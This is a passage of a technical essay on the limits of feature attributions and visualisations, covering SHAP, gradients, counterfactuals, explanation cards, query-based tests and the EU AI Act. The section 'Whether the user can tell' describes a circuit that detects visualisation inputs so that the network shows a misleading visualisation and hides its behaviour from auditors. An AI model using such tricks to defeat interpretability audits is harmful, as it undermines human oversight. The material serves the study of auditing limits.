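The proof drops E[X] from the exact score, a(1 − E[Xⁿ]) − (1 − E[X]), and this is correct only if the baseline has a mean of zero. This condition is missing from the proposition, which is false without it. With a single baseline of 0.8, the average of X² is still 0.64, but the score is 0.36a − 0.2, which is positive if a exceeds about 0.56. The signs then differ only for a between 0.5 and 0.56, or about 2 per cent of the time.

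Even with the condition added, the result is weaker than it looks, because it concerns only users who rely on the sign of the score. The score is 0.36a − 1, so someone who knew the class of models could calculate a, and from it the slope, every time. A score of −0.64, for example, gives a = 0.36/0.36 = 1 and a slope of 1. Moving the threshold from 0 to −0.82 would also separate all the rising models from all the falling ones. Theorem 3.3, by contrast, rules out a guarantee for every way of reading the scores.

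An error rate of 31 per cent understates how badly the sign of the score performs. About 69 per cent of these models fall at the example, so always answering "falls" would also be wrong about 31 per cent of the time. The sign is correct for every falling model but for fewer than 1 per cent of the rising ones. Its average sensitivity and specificity sum to about 1.01, and a guess that ignored the score would get 1.

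The contrast between 1.01 for the sign and 2 for the best threshold suggests what an average-case theorem about attributions would have to measure. Suppose training produces rising and falling models according to some distribution, and let P₀ and P₁ be the resulting distributions of scores for the two kinds. A standard result in statistics gives the best that any test can do on average:

specificity + sensitivity = 1 + TV(P₀, P₁),

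where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ give to any set of scores. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they do not overlap. Theorem 3.3 establishes only that some rising and some falling models share a score. If 90 per cent of rising models and 30 per cent of falling ones had positive scores, answering "rises" for positive scores would achieve 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 on average.

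### The comparison with "no free lunch" theorems

Geirhos and colleagues call their result, in spirit, a case of "no free lunch" for feature visualisation. The phrase refers to theorems about machine learning. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) describe two forms of these theorems in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The worst-case form states that for every learning algorithm there is a task on which it probably does poorly, although another algorithm does perfectly. The average form, due to Wolpert, states that every algorithm averages 50 per cent accuracy on unseen examples if all possible yes-or-no labellings are equally likely.

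The impossibility results for explanations are worst-case results, with a decoder in place of the learning algorithm. An average-case version for visualisations would need a similar assumption of uniformity. Suppose there were finitely many images, and a unit's activation for each were drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. After seeing the lowest and highest activations, a user would know only that each of the others was equally likely to lie anywhere between them. Guessing the midpoint would be the best strategy both on average and in the worst case, and the two extreme images would be useless. But under this assumption, two nearly identical photographs would have unrelated activations, which is generally not true of real networks.

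Goldblum and colleagues object to the uniform assumption in learning for much the same reason. They measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it, known as Kolmogorov complexity. At most one string of bits in about 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more, so uniformly drawn data are almost always incompressible, and no algorithm can learn from them. Real data are highly compressible. They also found that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns. Even language models with random, untrained parameters are biased towards simple sequences, and networks designed for images generalise on tables of data about airline delays. They conclude that the structure shared by real datasets removes the limits that the theorems seem to impose.

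This defence does not carry over directly to explanations. In learning, the problematic cases are complex, so a preference for simplicity excludes them. But the two ramps are equally simple, as are the rising and falling models that share an attribution score, so a preference for simplicity gives little reason to favour one member of either pair.

A network that responds one way to visualisations and another way to photographs needs extra machinery to distinguish them, so a preference for simple functions makes such a network less likely. If each additional bit needed to describe a function halves its probability, adding 100 bits of machinery makes the function about 10^30 times less likely. On this reasoning, units that behave completely differently on visualisations and photographs should be rare, unless training produces the necessary distinction for some other reason.

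A justified prior would change the conclusion. It would give each function a probability that reflects how often training produces it. If 90 per cent of the trained units with a given visualisation were late ramps and the rest early ramps, predicting 0 at the halfway point would have an expected error of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the midpoint guess. Such a prior is an assumption about the model, so Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist, which covers the assumptions behind the attribution method, would not supply it.

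### What is known about the functions that training finds

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) estimates such priors for very small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs. There are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible yes-or-no functions of these inputs, and the paper estimates how often each occurs by drawing 100 million random settings of the parameters. The probability of a function falls roughly as 2^−K, where K is an estimate of its complexity. But there are also about 2^K functions of complexity K, so the two effects roughly cancel, and complex functions are not rare as a group. The prior also depends on how the parameters are drawn. With a much wider spread of initial weights, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more likely than average, but complex functions became far more common, and SGD could not overcome this.

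In principle, one could study explanations in the same way, by drawing many networks, grouping those with the same explanation, and counting how often the answer to the user's question differs between networks in a group. For large networks, this runs into the open problem that Geirhos and colleagues describe. Newer theory does not fill the gap either. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), since retitled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, lets the function class depend on the learning algorithm but otherwise takes the trained function as given.

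A prior for one setting may not apply to another. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) points out that a bias towards simplicity helps a network generalise only if the data are simple in a similar sense, and probably hurts on more random data. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) examines tabular data, regression, shortcut learning and algorithmic tasks, and reports tasks for which the simplicity bias of ReLU networks is not the best choice. People often use SHAP on tabular data, for example to explain loan decisions.

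The amount of training data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, counting both the model and whatever it fails to predict. Suppose a model that relies on a hospital's watermark takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits to specify for each X-ray, while a model that recognises pneumonia takes 1,100 bits and leaves 0.1. The watermark model gives the shorter total description for fewer than 2,500 X-rays, and the pneumonia model gives the shorter one for more. Marty and colleagues found that, on a partly synthetic benchmark, neural networks followed the sequence of features that this theory predicts. In the X-ray example, a zero attribution for the watermark would deserve more suspicion if the classifier had learned from 1,000 X-rays than from 100,000, even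 if the attribution method were the same.

There is also direct evidence that trained networks lack the simplicity that explanations need. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that ReLU networks change sharply and sometimes rely on individual pixels. They trained networks that differed only in how much they rounded off the corner in the ReLU function, and measured how much fine-grained variation the gradients contained. On three image datasets, one of them at two resolutions, sharper corners produced noisier gradients on average. The noise in a gradient explanation therefore partly reflects the network itself. Methods such as SmoothGrad remove this noise by in effect explaining a smoother substitute for the network. Mehrpanah and colleagues call the resulting difference between the substitute and the original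 an explanation gap.

These results show that a general tendency towards simple functions doesn't rule out abrupt changes at the scale of a single pixel. A unit that depends on a single pixel, as in the image version of the two ramps, therefore seems less far-fetched. The results don't measure how often two trained units share a visualisation, or two trained models share an attribution, but behave differently.

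### Whether the user can tell

Even if misleading explanations are rare, users may need to know which ones they are. Suppose 2 per cent of units have misleading visualisations. A researcher who looks at 500 units to form hypotheses will be misled by ten visualisations on average, but later experiments can correct the mistakes. Someone deciding whether one particular unit is safe to rely on has no later experiments to correct a mistake, and cannot tell from the visualisation whether it is misleading.

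Users can estimate the rate of failure without a theory of SGD. If they test 100 randomly chosen units of a network on natural inputs and the visualisation misleads them about none, they can be 95 per cent confident that it would mislead them about fewer than 3 per cent of the network's units. The estimate applies only to that network and that kind of question. It also requires a random choice of units, so it is weak evidence about a unit that someone picked because its visualisation looked striking. The experiments in which people predicted activations better than chance provide evidence of this kind, though mostly for photographs with extreme activations.

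Such estimates also assume that nobody designed the network to mislead. Geirhos and colleagues show how little this takes. Let v be the activation of a unit that responds to doughnuts and w that of a unit that responds to feathers. A small added classifier outputs z = 1 for photographs and z = 0 for images from a visualisation search. The new unit computes

max(0, v − kz) + max(0, w + kz − k),

where k is at least as large as v and w. With v = 3, w = 7 and k = 10, its activation is 7 for a photograph and 3 for a visualisation. It therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. The researchers used this circuit to shuffle the visualisations of every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, and the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.146 to 68.744 per cent. A second method, which adds units that stay silent on photographs, gave all 512 units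 in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly the same visualisation without changing its accuracy at all.

Geirhos and colleagues don't know whether a company would ever do this to hide a model's behaviour from a regulator, but they conclude that an outside party can't reliably use visualisations to audit a model it did not train. The worst case matters to such an auditor because the developer chooses the function, and could choose one for which visualisations fail even if such failures are rare among ordinary networks.

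## Assumptions and richer explanations that make attributions informative

A user who cannot assume that a network is typical can get more out of an explanation by establishing something about the network that rules out the misleading functions, or by obtaining more than a single list of scores. Günther and colleagues study both approaches for gradients, SHAP and two kinds of explanation that consist of rules or altered inputs instead of scores. They ask whether the user has learned anything substantial about the model, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues test whether the scores determine the answer to one chosen question.

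### Measuring what an explanation rules out

The user starts with the function class F, the example x₀ and the model's output there. One set of functions remains possible before the explanation and another after it:

F_predict = all functions g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀),

F_explain = all functions g in F_predict for which the explanation at x₀ would also be correct.

An explanation that repeats the output leaves F_explain equal to F_predict, and one that excludes only a few functions is hardly more informative. For example, a decision tree splits the input space into boxes, called leaves, and gives the same output throughout each one. Its gradient is zero everywhere except at the edges of the boxes, so a zero gradient at x₀ excludes only trees with an edge exactly there. Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation informative only if F_explain is less complex than F_predict.

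Their measure is Rademacher complexity, which is how well a set of functions can fit random labels. Draw n inputs at random and toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1. Then pick the function in the set whose outputs match the labels best, and average over many draws:

R_n(F) = E[ max over g in F of (σ₁g(x₁) + … + σₙg(xₙ))/n ],

where σ₁ to σₙ are the labels. A single function averages zero, because it cannot adapt to the coin tosses. A set of functions with outputs between −1 and 1 that can fit every labelling averages 1.

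For example, suppose a user knows that a model is a straight line with a slope between −1 and 1 and that it outputs 0 at x₀ = 0.5. If the two inputs drawn are 0 and 1, the best line for each labelling is as follows.

| Labels at 0 and 1 | Best slope | Average of label × output |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | any | 0 |
| +1, −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| −1, +1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −1, −1 | any | 0 |

The four results average 0.25. If the gradient is 0.6, only one line remains. Its results are 0, −0.3, 0.3 and 0, which average zero, so the gradient is informative.

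With n = 1, the complexity at each input is half the distance between the lowest and highest outputs still possible there. This is the smallest worst-case error a user can achieve, and guessing the midpoint achieves it. An explanation is therefore informative for n = 1 if it reduces this worst-case error on average over inputs.

Each pair of main results identifies a large class of functions for which the explanation is uninformative and a smaller class for which it is informative.

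| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions | functions with limited slope and curvature |
| SHAP | decision trees of any depth | decision trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | decision trees of any depth | decision trees of limited depth |
| Counterfactual | all differentiable functions | functions with a known Lipschitz limit |

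In the first column of results, all outputs lie between −1 and 1.

### Gradients

The proof that gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions starts with the function in F_predict that best fits some random labels. Its gradient at x₀ may be wrong, but changing the function in a tiny neighbourhood of x₀ can correct it. If the neighbourhood is small enough, the random inputs almost certainly lie outside it, so the altered function fits the labels just as well and the complexity therefore stays the same.

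Knowing that the function is nearly linear doesn't help if it can have small ripples. For instance, x + 0.01 sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of x, but its slope varies between −9 and 11, so a gradient taken at one point mostly reflects the ripple.

The argument fails if the slope is bounded and can change only gradually. Suppose a model has one feature, an output of 0.5 at x₀, and a slope that always lies between −2 and 2 and changes by at most 10 per unit of distance. Without the gradient at x₀, the user knows only that the output after a step of 0.1 to the right will be between 0.3 and 0.7. If the gradient is 1, the output must be between 0.55 and 0.65. After a step of 0.5, the output could be anywhere between −0.5 and 1.5 without the gradient, and the same gradient narrows this only to between −0.05 and 1.45.

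Limiting the slope alone is not enough, because the function could still turn sharply right beside x₀. How much the user learns from the gradient depends on the limit on curvature. If the slope in this example can change by up to β per unit, a gradient of 1 narrows the range of possible outputs by at most 5/β at any distance, which is 0.5 when β is 10 and 0.005 when β is 1,000. The gradient meets the definition of informative in both cases, but it has little practical use in the second. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure how much information an explanation contains, and they leave open which values of β would make gradients useful.

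### SHAP scores and anchors on decision trees

SHAP need not do better than the gradient, even though it averages outputs over much of the input space. Its scores at x₀ depend only on the model's average output and the model's outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. If the features are continuous, a randomly drawn input almost never shares an exact value with x₀. A tree of unlimited depth can therefore enclose each random input in a leaf small enough to exclude all inputs that share a value with x₀. It can then fit any labels for the random inputs and adjust its outputs elsewhere to keep the scores and the average output unchanged.

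The result also holds for additive models whose component functions are trees of unlimited depth. SHAP recovers each component's value at x₀ exactly, but the component can have almost any value a short distance away.

A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, so it cannot satisfy every constraint at once. An invented example with a single split shows how this limit makes SHAP informative. The one feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, outputs lie between −1 and 1, and the input x₀ = 0.1 has an output of 1 and a SHAP score of 1. The average output is therefore 0. If the split is at s, the output to its right must be −s/(1 − s), which stays at or above −1 only if s is at most 0.5. The user can conclude that the output is negative for every input above 0.5. With unlimited depth, the output at any one of those inputs could be anything from −1 to 1.

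The general proof for trees of limited depth K requires enough random inputs to use up all the leaves, which means at least 2^K inputs. This minimum is 8 for a depth of 3 but more than a million for a depth of 20, so the guarantee matters only for fairly shallow trees.

Strong dependence between features can make SHAP uninformative even for simple functions. Suppose two features are always equal in the data. The common version of SHAP combines them independently, so it also evaluates the model at inputs where they differ. Günther and colleagues show that, for functions that are constant on each square of a known grid and average zero on the data, outputs away from the diagonal can produce the required scores without affecting any output on the diagonal, where the two features are equal.

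An anchor is a rule that describes a box of inputs around the example, such as "income above 40,000 and age between 30 and 50". Its precision is the share of inputs in the box that the model classifies the same way as the example. If the precision is 1, the anchor is informative for any class of trees, because it fixes the label throughout the box. If the precision is lower, a tree of unlimited depth can use tiny leaves to fit any labels inside the box and still match the stated precision.

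### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is an altered input that the model would classify differently, such as the same loan application with higher savings. Most algorithms return a nearby input of this kind but don't guarantee that it is the nearest. Günther and colleagues call such an input a weak counterfactual. It specifies the model's label at only one input, and a differentiable function can match that label and still fit any labels at randomly drawn inputs.

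With a Lipschitz limit, a counterfactual also gives information about nearby inputs. Suppose a positive output means approval and the output changes by at most twice the change in the input. If the output at the counterfactual is 0.3, every application within a distance of 0.15 is also approved. The proof requires the user to know the output, not just the label, because an output barely above zero would guarantee approval only very close to the counterfactual.

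A strong counterfactual is the nearest input to an example that has a different label. If it lies at a distance of 0.4, every closer input has the same label as the example. Such a counterfactual is informative even for arbitrarily complex functions, as are anchors with a precision of 1. The paper's original title, which claimed that informative explanations exist only for simple functions, was therefore too strong. These explanations can still be hard to find, because proving that a counterfactual is the nearest one requires checking every closer input.

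### Useful explanations that count as uninformative

Günther and colleagues conclude that without simplicity or local stability, users can deduce no "tangible information" from current explanations. They also hold that an explanation must be informative to be useful. Their own example of anchors contradicts this. An anchor with a precision of 0.99 is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, yet it lets a user predict the label of a random input in the box with 99 per cent accuracy.

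The discrepancy arises because Rademacher complexity lets one choose the function after drawing the random inputs, so one can pick a tree whose rare exceptions fall exactly on those inputs. In practice, the lender fixes the model before the next applicant arrives, so an exception that covers 1 per cent of the box has only a 1 per cent chance of affecting that applicant.

SHAP scores can be useful in the same way. If the output at the example is 1 and the scores sum to 0.02, the average output is 0.98. Since no output exceeds 1, fewer than 2 per cent of inputs can have a negative output, however deep the tree is. The complexity of the remaining functions is nevertheless unchanged. (If the average is exactly 1, the output must be 1 almost everywhere and the complexity drops to zero. The proposition about SHAP on deep trees, which Günther and colleagues state for every tree, fails for this one.)

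The gradient is another counterexample. It correctly gives the direction of very small changes, but the complexity measure does not reflect this because random inputs almost never fall that close to x₀.

These cases limit what the negative results mean for users. The negative results rule out any reduction in how flexibly the remaining functions can fit a finite sample, but they don't rule out every useful inference. The positive results don't guarantee that an explanation is useful, because they count any reduction in complexity, however small or irrelevant to the user's decision.

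### Scores that hold throughout a neighbourhood

The provider of an explanation can certify how the model behaves near the example instead of making an assumption about the whole model. Günther and colleagues call a gradient explanation locally stable if it comes with a radius r and a number δ such that, within that radius, the gradient changes by at most δ times the distance between two inputs. Such an explanation is informative for the class of all differentiable functions with limited slope, whereas the gradient alone is not. If the gradient is 1, r is 0.1 and δ is 2, a step of 0.1 raises the output by between 0.09 and 0.11, so the applicant knows that the change helps and roughly how much.

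Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, extend the idea to SHAP. The provider specifies a region around the example and a tolerance for each feature, which is the most that its score can change within that region. Since the scores sum to the output minus its average, the output can change by no more than the sum of the tolerances. If there are ten features with a tolerance of 0.01 each, and the output at the example, f(x₀), is 0.7, then the output stays between 0.6 and 0.8 throughout the region. For outputs between 0 and 1, the explanation is informative, by the theorem, if the tolerances sum to less than f(x₀) or less than 1 − f(x₀).

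This proof uses only the prediction and the tolerances, not the scores. The scores also still do not show the direction of a change. In the credit example, both lending models had an output of 0.55 and a score of 0.20 at 30 per cent utilisation. Between 20 and 40 per cent, the score changes by at most 0.05 in either model, so both have the same locally stable explanation. That explanation is informative by the theorem, but the applicant should raise utilisation under one model and lower it under the other.

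Counterfactuals benefit more clearly from this kind of certificate. The 2026 paper calls a counterfactual stable if it lies inside a box of inputs that all have the desired label. It calls a counterfactual stable around the input if similar applicants are also rejected and would also succeed by making the same change. Either property makes a counterfactual informative for all continuous functions. Knowing only that even larger savings would also lead to approval is not enough, because this fixes the label only along a single line.

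The proposed "explanation card" describes these properties in words. In one example, a decision tree trained on German credit data rejects an applicant, who is advised to save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice remains valid if the applicant saves more, but only as long as they do not open a checking account. It also includes a warning that changes in other features, such as the applicant's job, may change the decision. An ordinary counterfactual would omit both the condition and the warning. The box is easy to find here because every leaf of a decision tree is a box. For a neural network, the provider would have to prove that no input in the box gets the wrong label.

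In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2025) also explain regions rather than single points. They argue that Shapley values and LIME cannot reliably identify the features that matter locally, even if the features are independent and the computation is exact. Their method, R-LOCO, divides the input space into regions where similar features matter and calculates importance within each region. They report that this is more faithful and avoids unstable explanations. However, a region's importance score does not by itself show which way to change a feature.

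### Scores at many points

In an additive model, SHAP scores at many examples trace out each feature's own function up to a constant, as in the plots mentioned earlier. With two features and ten examples that share no feature values, the scores give ten values of each function, up to that constant. Adding one value from each function to the model's average output gives its output at each of the 100 combinations of feature values. The average output is the prediction at any one example minus the sum of that example's scores.

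This seems to conflict with a remark by Günther and colleagues that any number of uninformative explanations remain uninformative together. That remark does not follow from their definition. Suppose there are two possible inputs and four possible functions, with outputs (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). One explanation leaves only the first two functions, and another excludes only (1, 1). After either explanation, each input could still have an output of 0 or 1, so the complexity for n = 1 remains 0.5. Together, the explanations leave only (0, 0).

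The remark is more justified for SHAP on additive models with very deep components, since their functions can take any shape between the ten known values. To fill the gaps, the user needs a limit on how steep the functions are. If a feature's known values are 0.1 apart and its function has a slope of at most 2, estimating the function from the nearest known value gives an error of at most 0.1. Many scores therefore add to an assumption about the model but do not replace it.

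Interactions between features are a bigger problem, because they can make the plot slope the wrong way. One case is the model f = 3x₁ − 4x₁x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0), on examples where x₂ is 1.

| x₁ | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −1.2 | −0.6 |

The score of x₁ rises with x₁ while the output falls, because the score of x₂ falls twice as fast. Günther and colleagues found the same pattern in a model of 100 boosted trees trained on heart disease data. Among the 50 patients most similar to one patient, the scores for age increased with age, but raising that patient's age in the model lowered the predicted risk. Around another patient, the same model was close to additive and the plot was a reasonable guide.

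One proposal is to measure how much a feature's score still varies when that feature is held constant. If this leftover variance averages at most ε for each of the d features, an additive model matches f in the region with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. With ten features and a leftover standard deviation of 0.01 for each, ε is 0.0001 and the root mean squared error is at most 0.1. This bound applies to the average over the region, so the error for a particular patient could be larger.

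The explanation card for SHAP therefore adds a direct check, a band around the plot. To calculate it, the researchers vary the feature for each of the 50 neighbours, shift the resulting curve of outputs so that it passes through that patient's point in the plot, and take the highest and lowest of these curves at each value. The scores set only the height of each curve. Its shape comes from the altered inputs and shows how the output responds to the feature. A narrow band means that the plot describes all 50 patients well, and a wide one means that the doctor should not read the effect of age from the plot. The band covers only the patients tested, and "similar" patients may not be very similar, since the region in the published card includes ages from 29 to 62 and cholesterol from 157 to 325 mg/dl.

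### Rebuilding attribution from simpler functions

Another response is to change what attribution scores are supposed to measure. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They consider methods that satisfy completeness, give a score of zero to features that the model ignores, and give a sum of models the sum of their scores. For smooth models, any such method produces the gradient multiplied by the difference between the example and the baseline, plus a remainder. If the features lie between 0 and 1 and small changes to the model cause only small changes in its scores, the size of the remainder is at most

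L × d × M / 2,

where d is the number of features, M is the greatest curvature of the model, and L limits how strongly the scores respond to changes in the model.

This shows that such methods nearly agree on nearly linear models, but it reveals little about strongly curved ones. For the earlier parabola 12z − 16z², with the baseline at 0 and the example at 0.5, the score is 2. The gradient is −4, which gives −2 when multiplied by 0.5, so the remainder is 4 and reverses the sign. The bound also grows with the number of features, so it is very loose for images.

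Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only the rule for sums. They begin with functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, decide what the scores for these should be, and approximate any continuous model by a sum of such functions. With two features, a box might include values of x₁ from 0.2 to 0.4 and all values of x₂ from 0 to 1. For an example inside this box, one of their scoring rules gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0.2, since x₂ could have any value without leaving the box. Adding up the boxes gives, for a whole model,

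score of x₁ = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy.

This is the average output when x₁ keeps its value and the other feature varies, which is what partial dependence plots show. Other rules for scoring boxes lead to other existing methods.

The new score has a clear meaning, but a single score still doesn't show how the output responds to a change. With only one feature, the score equals the output. If the model is f = x₂, the ignored feature x₁ has a score of 0.5 at every input. A user would have to compare x₁'s scores at different values to find out that it has no effect. In an additive model, this comparison again recovers the feature's function. The choice of starting point therefore affects what the scores mean more than how much a user can infer from one of them.

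### Securing an assumption for a real model

A developer can make some of these assumptions true by design. In an additive model, for example, each feature contributes separately, so the model cannot represent interactions. Suppose two features are each +1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and the correct label is their product. An additive model can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly (75 per cent accuracy), whereas a model with an interaction can classify all four. If the real relationship is nearly additive, the loss of accuracy may be negligible, but the developer has to measure it on the task in question.

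The output of a 1-Lipschitz network changes by at most as much as its input. Such a network can be built from layers that each have this property. When the sign of the output determines the class, this limit alone does not reduce accuracy, but it also provides no useful information. Suppose an ordinary network's output can change by at most 100 times the change in its input. If the output is 0.5, the label is guaranteed not to change within a distance of 0.005. Dividing every output by 100 makes the network 1-Lipschitz, but the output is then 0.005 and the guarantee covers the same distance. To be useful, the network must also have large outputs relative to the limit, and training for this may reduce accuracy where examples of different classes lie close together.

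Gradients need limited curvature as well. An ordinary ReLU network doesn't satisfy this assumption because its slope jumps wherever two linear pieces meet. Smoother activation functions avoid these jumps. Günther and colleagues point out that other researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature, and take this as a sign that limited curvature still permits fairly complex functions. But the limit may still be too high for gradients to support a particular decision, as the example with β showed.

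A developer who discloses a region of stability can keep the existing model and its accuracy. But the region may be tiny, and then the user mainly learns not to rely on the explanation. That is useful to know, but it gives a rejected applicant nothing to act on.

Disclosure also requires trust. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study auditors or groups of users who pool a model's decisions and explanations to check whether they are consistent. They prove upper and lower limits on the number of queries this takes, and conclude that such auditing is hard. A simple calculation suggests why it might be hard when auditors have to rely on naturally occurring cases. If ten features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a box that covers a tenth of each range contains one case in ten billion. Even a million users would probably include nobody else in that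 box, so no other user's decision could contradict the explanation.

### Explanations under the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

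In 2025, Günther and colleagues wrote that they found it hard to imagine that current explanation algorithms could be appropriate under the Act without additional information. This applies even when the provider is honest, because their results do not depend on anyone manipulating the explanation. Their 2026 paper proposes explanation cards to supply this information. It relies mainly on Article 13, which requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". A provider could give the cards to a bank or hospital, which could then use them to prepare explanations for the people affected. Under the 2026 amendments, Article 13 applies from December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2028 to those built into regulated products. Technical standards for meeting its requirements are still in preparation.

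The legal conclusion is less certain than the theorems. The Act does not define a meaningful explanation in terms of function classes, and a court might well find an anchor with 99 per cent precision meaningful even though it is uninformative in the mathematical sense. Explaining a system's role in a decision may also depend on facts about the organisation's procedure, which attributions do not include. The legal argument is stronger when a provider presents a SHAP score as advice about what to change, because the applicant may then act on an inference the score does not support.

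Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* defends simplified explanations by comparing them with scientific models. The ideal gas law ignores the size of molecules and the attraction between them, yet it explains how gases behave, and engineers can explain why an overloaded bridge will collapse without modern physics. The comparison shows that omissions don't disqualify an explanation, but engineers also know roughly when the ideal gas law is accurate and how large its errors are. A SHAP score usually comes with neither, and a region of stability or an error band is meant to supply this information.

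## Answering the question by querying the model

The error band on an explanation card shows how a model responds to a feature because it comes from running the model on altered inputs. A user who can run the model could therefore skip the SHAP scores and look at the outputs directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. The user decides what they want to know, then runs the model on altered inputs until the outputs answer the question.

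Evaluating the model once is enough to answer some questions. In the credit example, an applicant considering a utilisation of 24 per cent can enter that figure and get an output of 0.52 from model A or 0.58 from model B, although the attribution score is the same for both. Questions about a range of changes are harder, because the range contains infinitely many inputs and the model's output might change at only a few of them.

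### A test for irrelevant features

Theorem 5.1 covers spurious-feature detection for L-Lipschitz models. The task is to decide whether the output stays the same as a feature varies over a range or changes by at least ε somewhere in that range. The test draws n values of the feature at random from the range, evaluates the model on each, and subtracts the output for the original example. It classifies the feature as unused if every difference is zero, and as used otherwise.

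If the model really does ignore the feature, every difference is zero, so the specificity is 1. The sensitivity depends on how wide a target the random values have to hit. Suppose the output differs by ε at some value z. Because the model is L-Lipschitz, the difference cannot shrink to zero within a distance of ε/L from z, so it is non-zero over a stretch of width 2ε/L around z. If the whole range has width w, one random value misses this stretch with a probability of at most 1 − 2ε/(Lw), and n independent values give

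sensitivity ≥ 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lw))ⁿ.

In the worked example, the user wants to detect a change of 1 per cent in the output when the feature varies over 5 per cent of its scale, and L is 1. The stretch is then 0.02 wide in a range of 0.05, so each value has a 0.4 probability of falling within it. Four values give a sensitivity of 87 per cent and five give 92 per cent, so five queries are enough to reach 90 per cent.

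The main text of the paper describes a test that rejects only if a difference exceeds ε. This test can fail every time, because a difference that peaks at exactly ε never exceeds it. The proof applies to the test in Appendix D, which rejects if any difference exceeds zero.

With a threshold of zero, the verdict on a real network would nearly always be "uses it", because training rarely makes a network ignore a feature completely and almost any query would produce some tiny difference. A threshold τ between 0 and ε is more practical. The test then never rejects a model whose output changes by τ or less, but the target shrinks to a width of 2(ε − τ)/L. With τ = 0.002, the worked example needs six queries instead of five.

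### Peaks at the edge of the range

The derivation assumes that the whole stretch around z lies within the range. If the output differs most at the edge of the range, half of the stretch lies outside it and is never tested. In the worked example, the half inside the range is 0.01 wide, each queried value falls in it with a probability of 0.2, and five queries guarantee a sensitivity of only 67 per cent. Reaching 90 per cent takes eleven queries. The proof in Appendix D does not account for this case.

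Evenly spaced values avoid the problem. Dividing the range into three equal parts and querying the middle of each puts every value within 0.0084 of a query. This is less than 0.01, so the test always detects a change of 0.01, wherever it peaks. If the example lies at the centre of the range, it is one of the three values, so only two new evaluations are needed. For a single feature, a fixed grid needs fewer evaluations than random sampling and is more reliable.

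### Why ten features cost so much more than one

Testing features one at a time can miss joint effects, as with the two-pixel watermark, where darkening either pixel alone changed nothing. A user who wants to rule out such effects has to vary the features together.

Theorem 5.1 extends to this case if distance means the largest change in any one feature. The region where the difference must be non-zero is then a box. With m features, a random input falls inside the box with probability (2ε/(Lw))^m, because it must be within the box's limits for every feature. For ten features in the worked example, this probability is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500, so the formula gives about 22,000 queries for 90 per cent sensitivity. The paper rounds this to 20,000.

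If the peak is in a corner of the range, the box is half as wide in every dimension, so its volume is smaller by a factor of 2¹⁰.

| Features varied together | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random queries for 90% sensitivity, published formula | 5 | 14 | 224 | about 22,000 |
| The same, with the peak in a corner | 11 | 57 | 7,195 | about 22.5 million |
| Grid with three values per feature, certain to detect | 3 | 9 | 243 | 59,049 |

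With 22,000 random queries, the chance of finding a peak in a corner is only about 0.2 per cent. The grid always finds the peak and uses less than three times as many queries.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which is 922 queries for ten features. Two boxes of width 0.02 fit side by side into a range of 0.05, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 separate boxes fit into the ten-dimensional range. The model could be any of 1,024 models, each constant except for a peak of height 0.01 in a different box. A single query can land in only one box, so a test that never rejects a constant model needs at least 0.9 × 1,024 queries, or 922, to find the peak with a probability of 90 per cent whichever of these models it is run on. Choosing later queries based on earlier outputs does not help, because all the outputs are identical until a query hits the peak.

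The bound and the formula both grow exponentially with the number of features, but for ten features they differ by a factor of more than 20. Peaks at the edges close most of this gap. Each needs only half the room, so a feature's range can hold one at each end and another peak in the middle without overlap. That makes 3¹⁰ positions, all possible except the one centred on the example, where the difference is zero by definition. By the same counting argument, a test needs at least 53,144 queries. No test can therefore achieve the published formula's guarantee with 22,000 queries, and the grid of 59,049 is close to the best possible.

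### Why the same assumption does not rescue attributions

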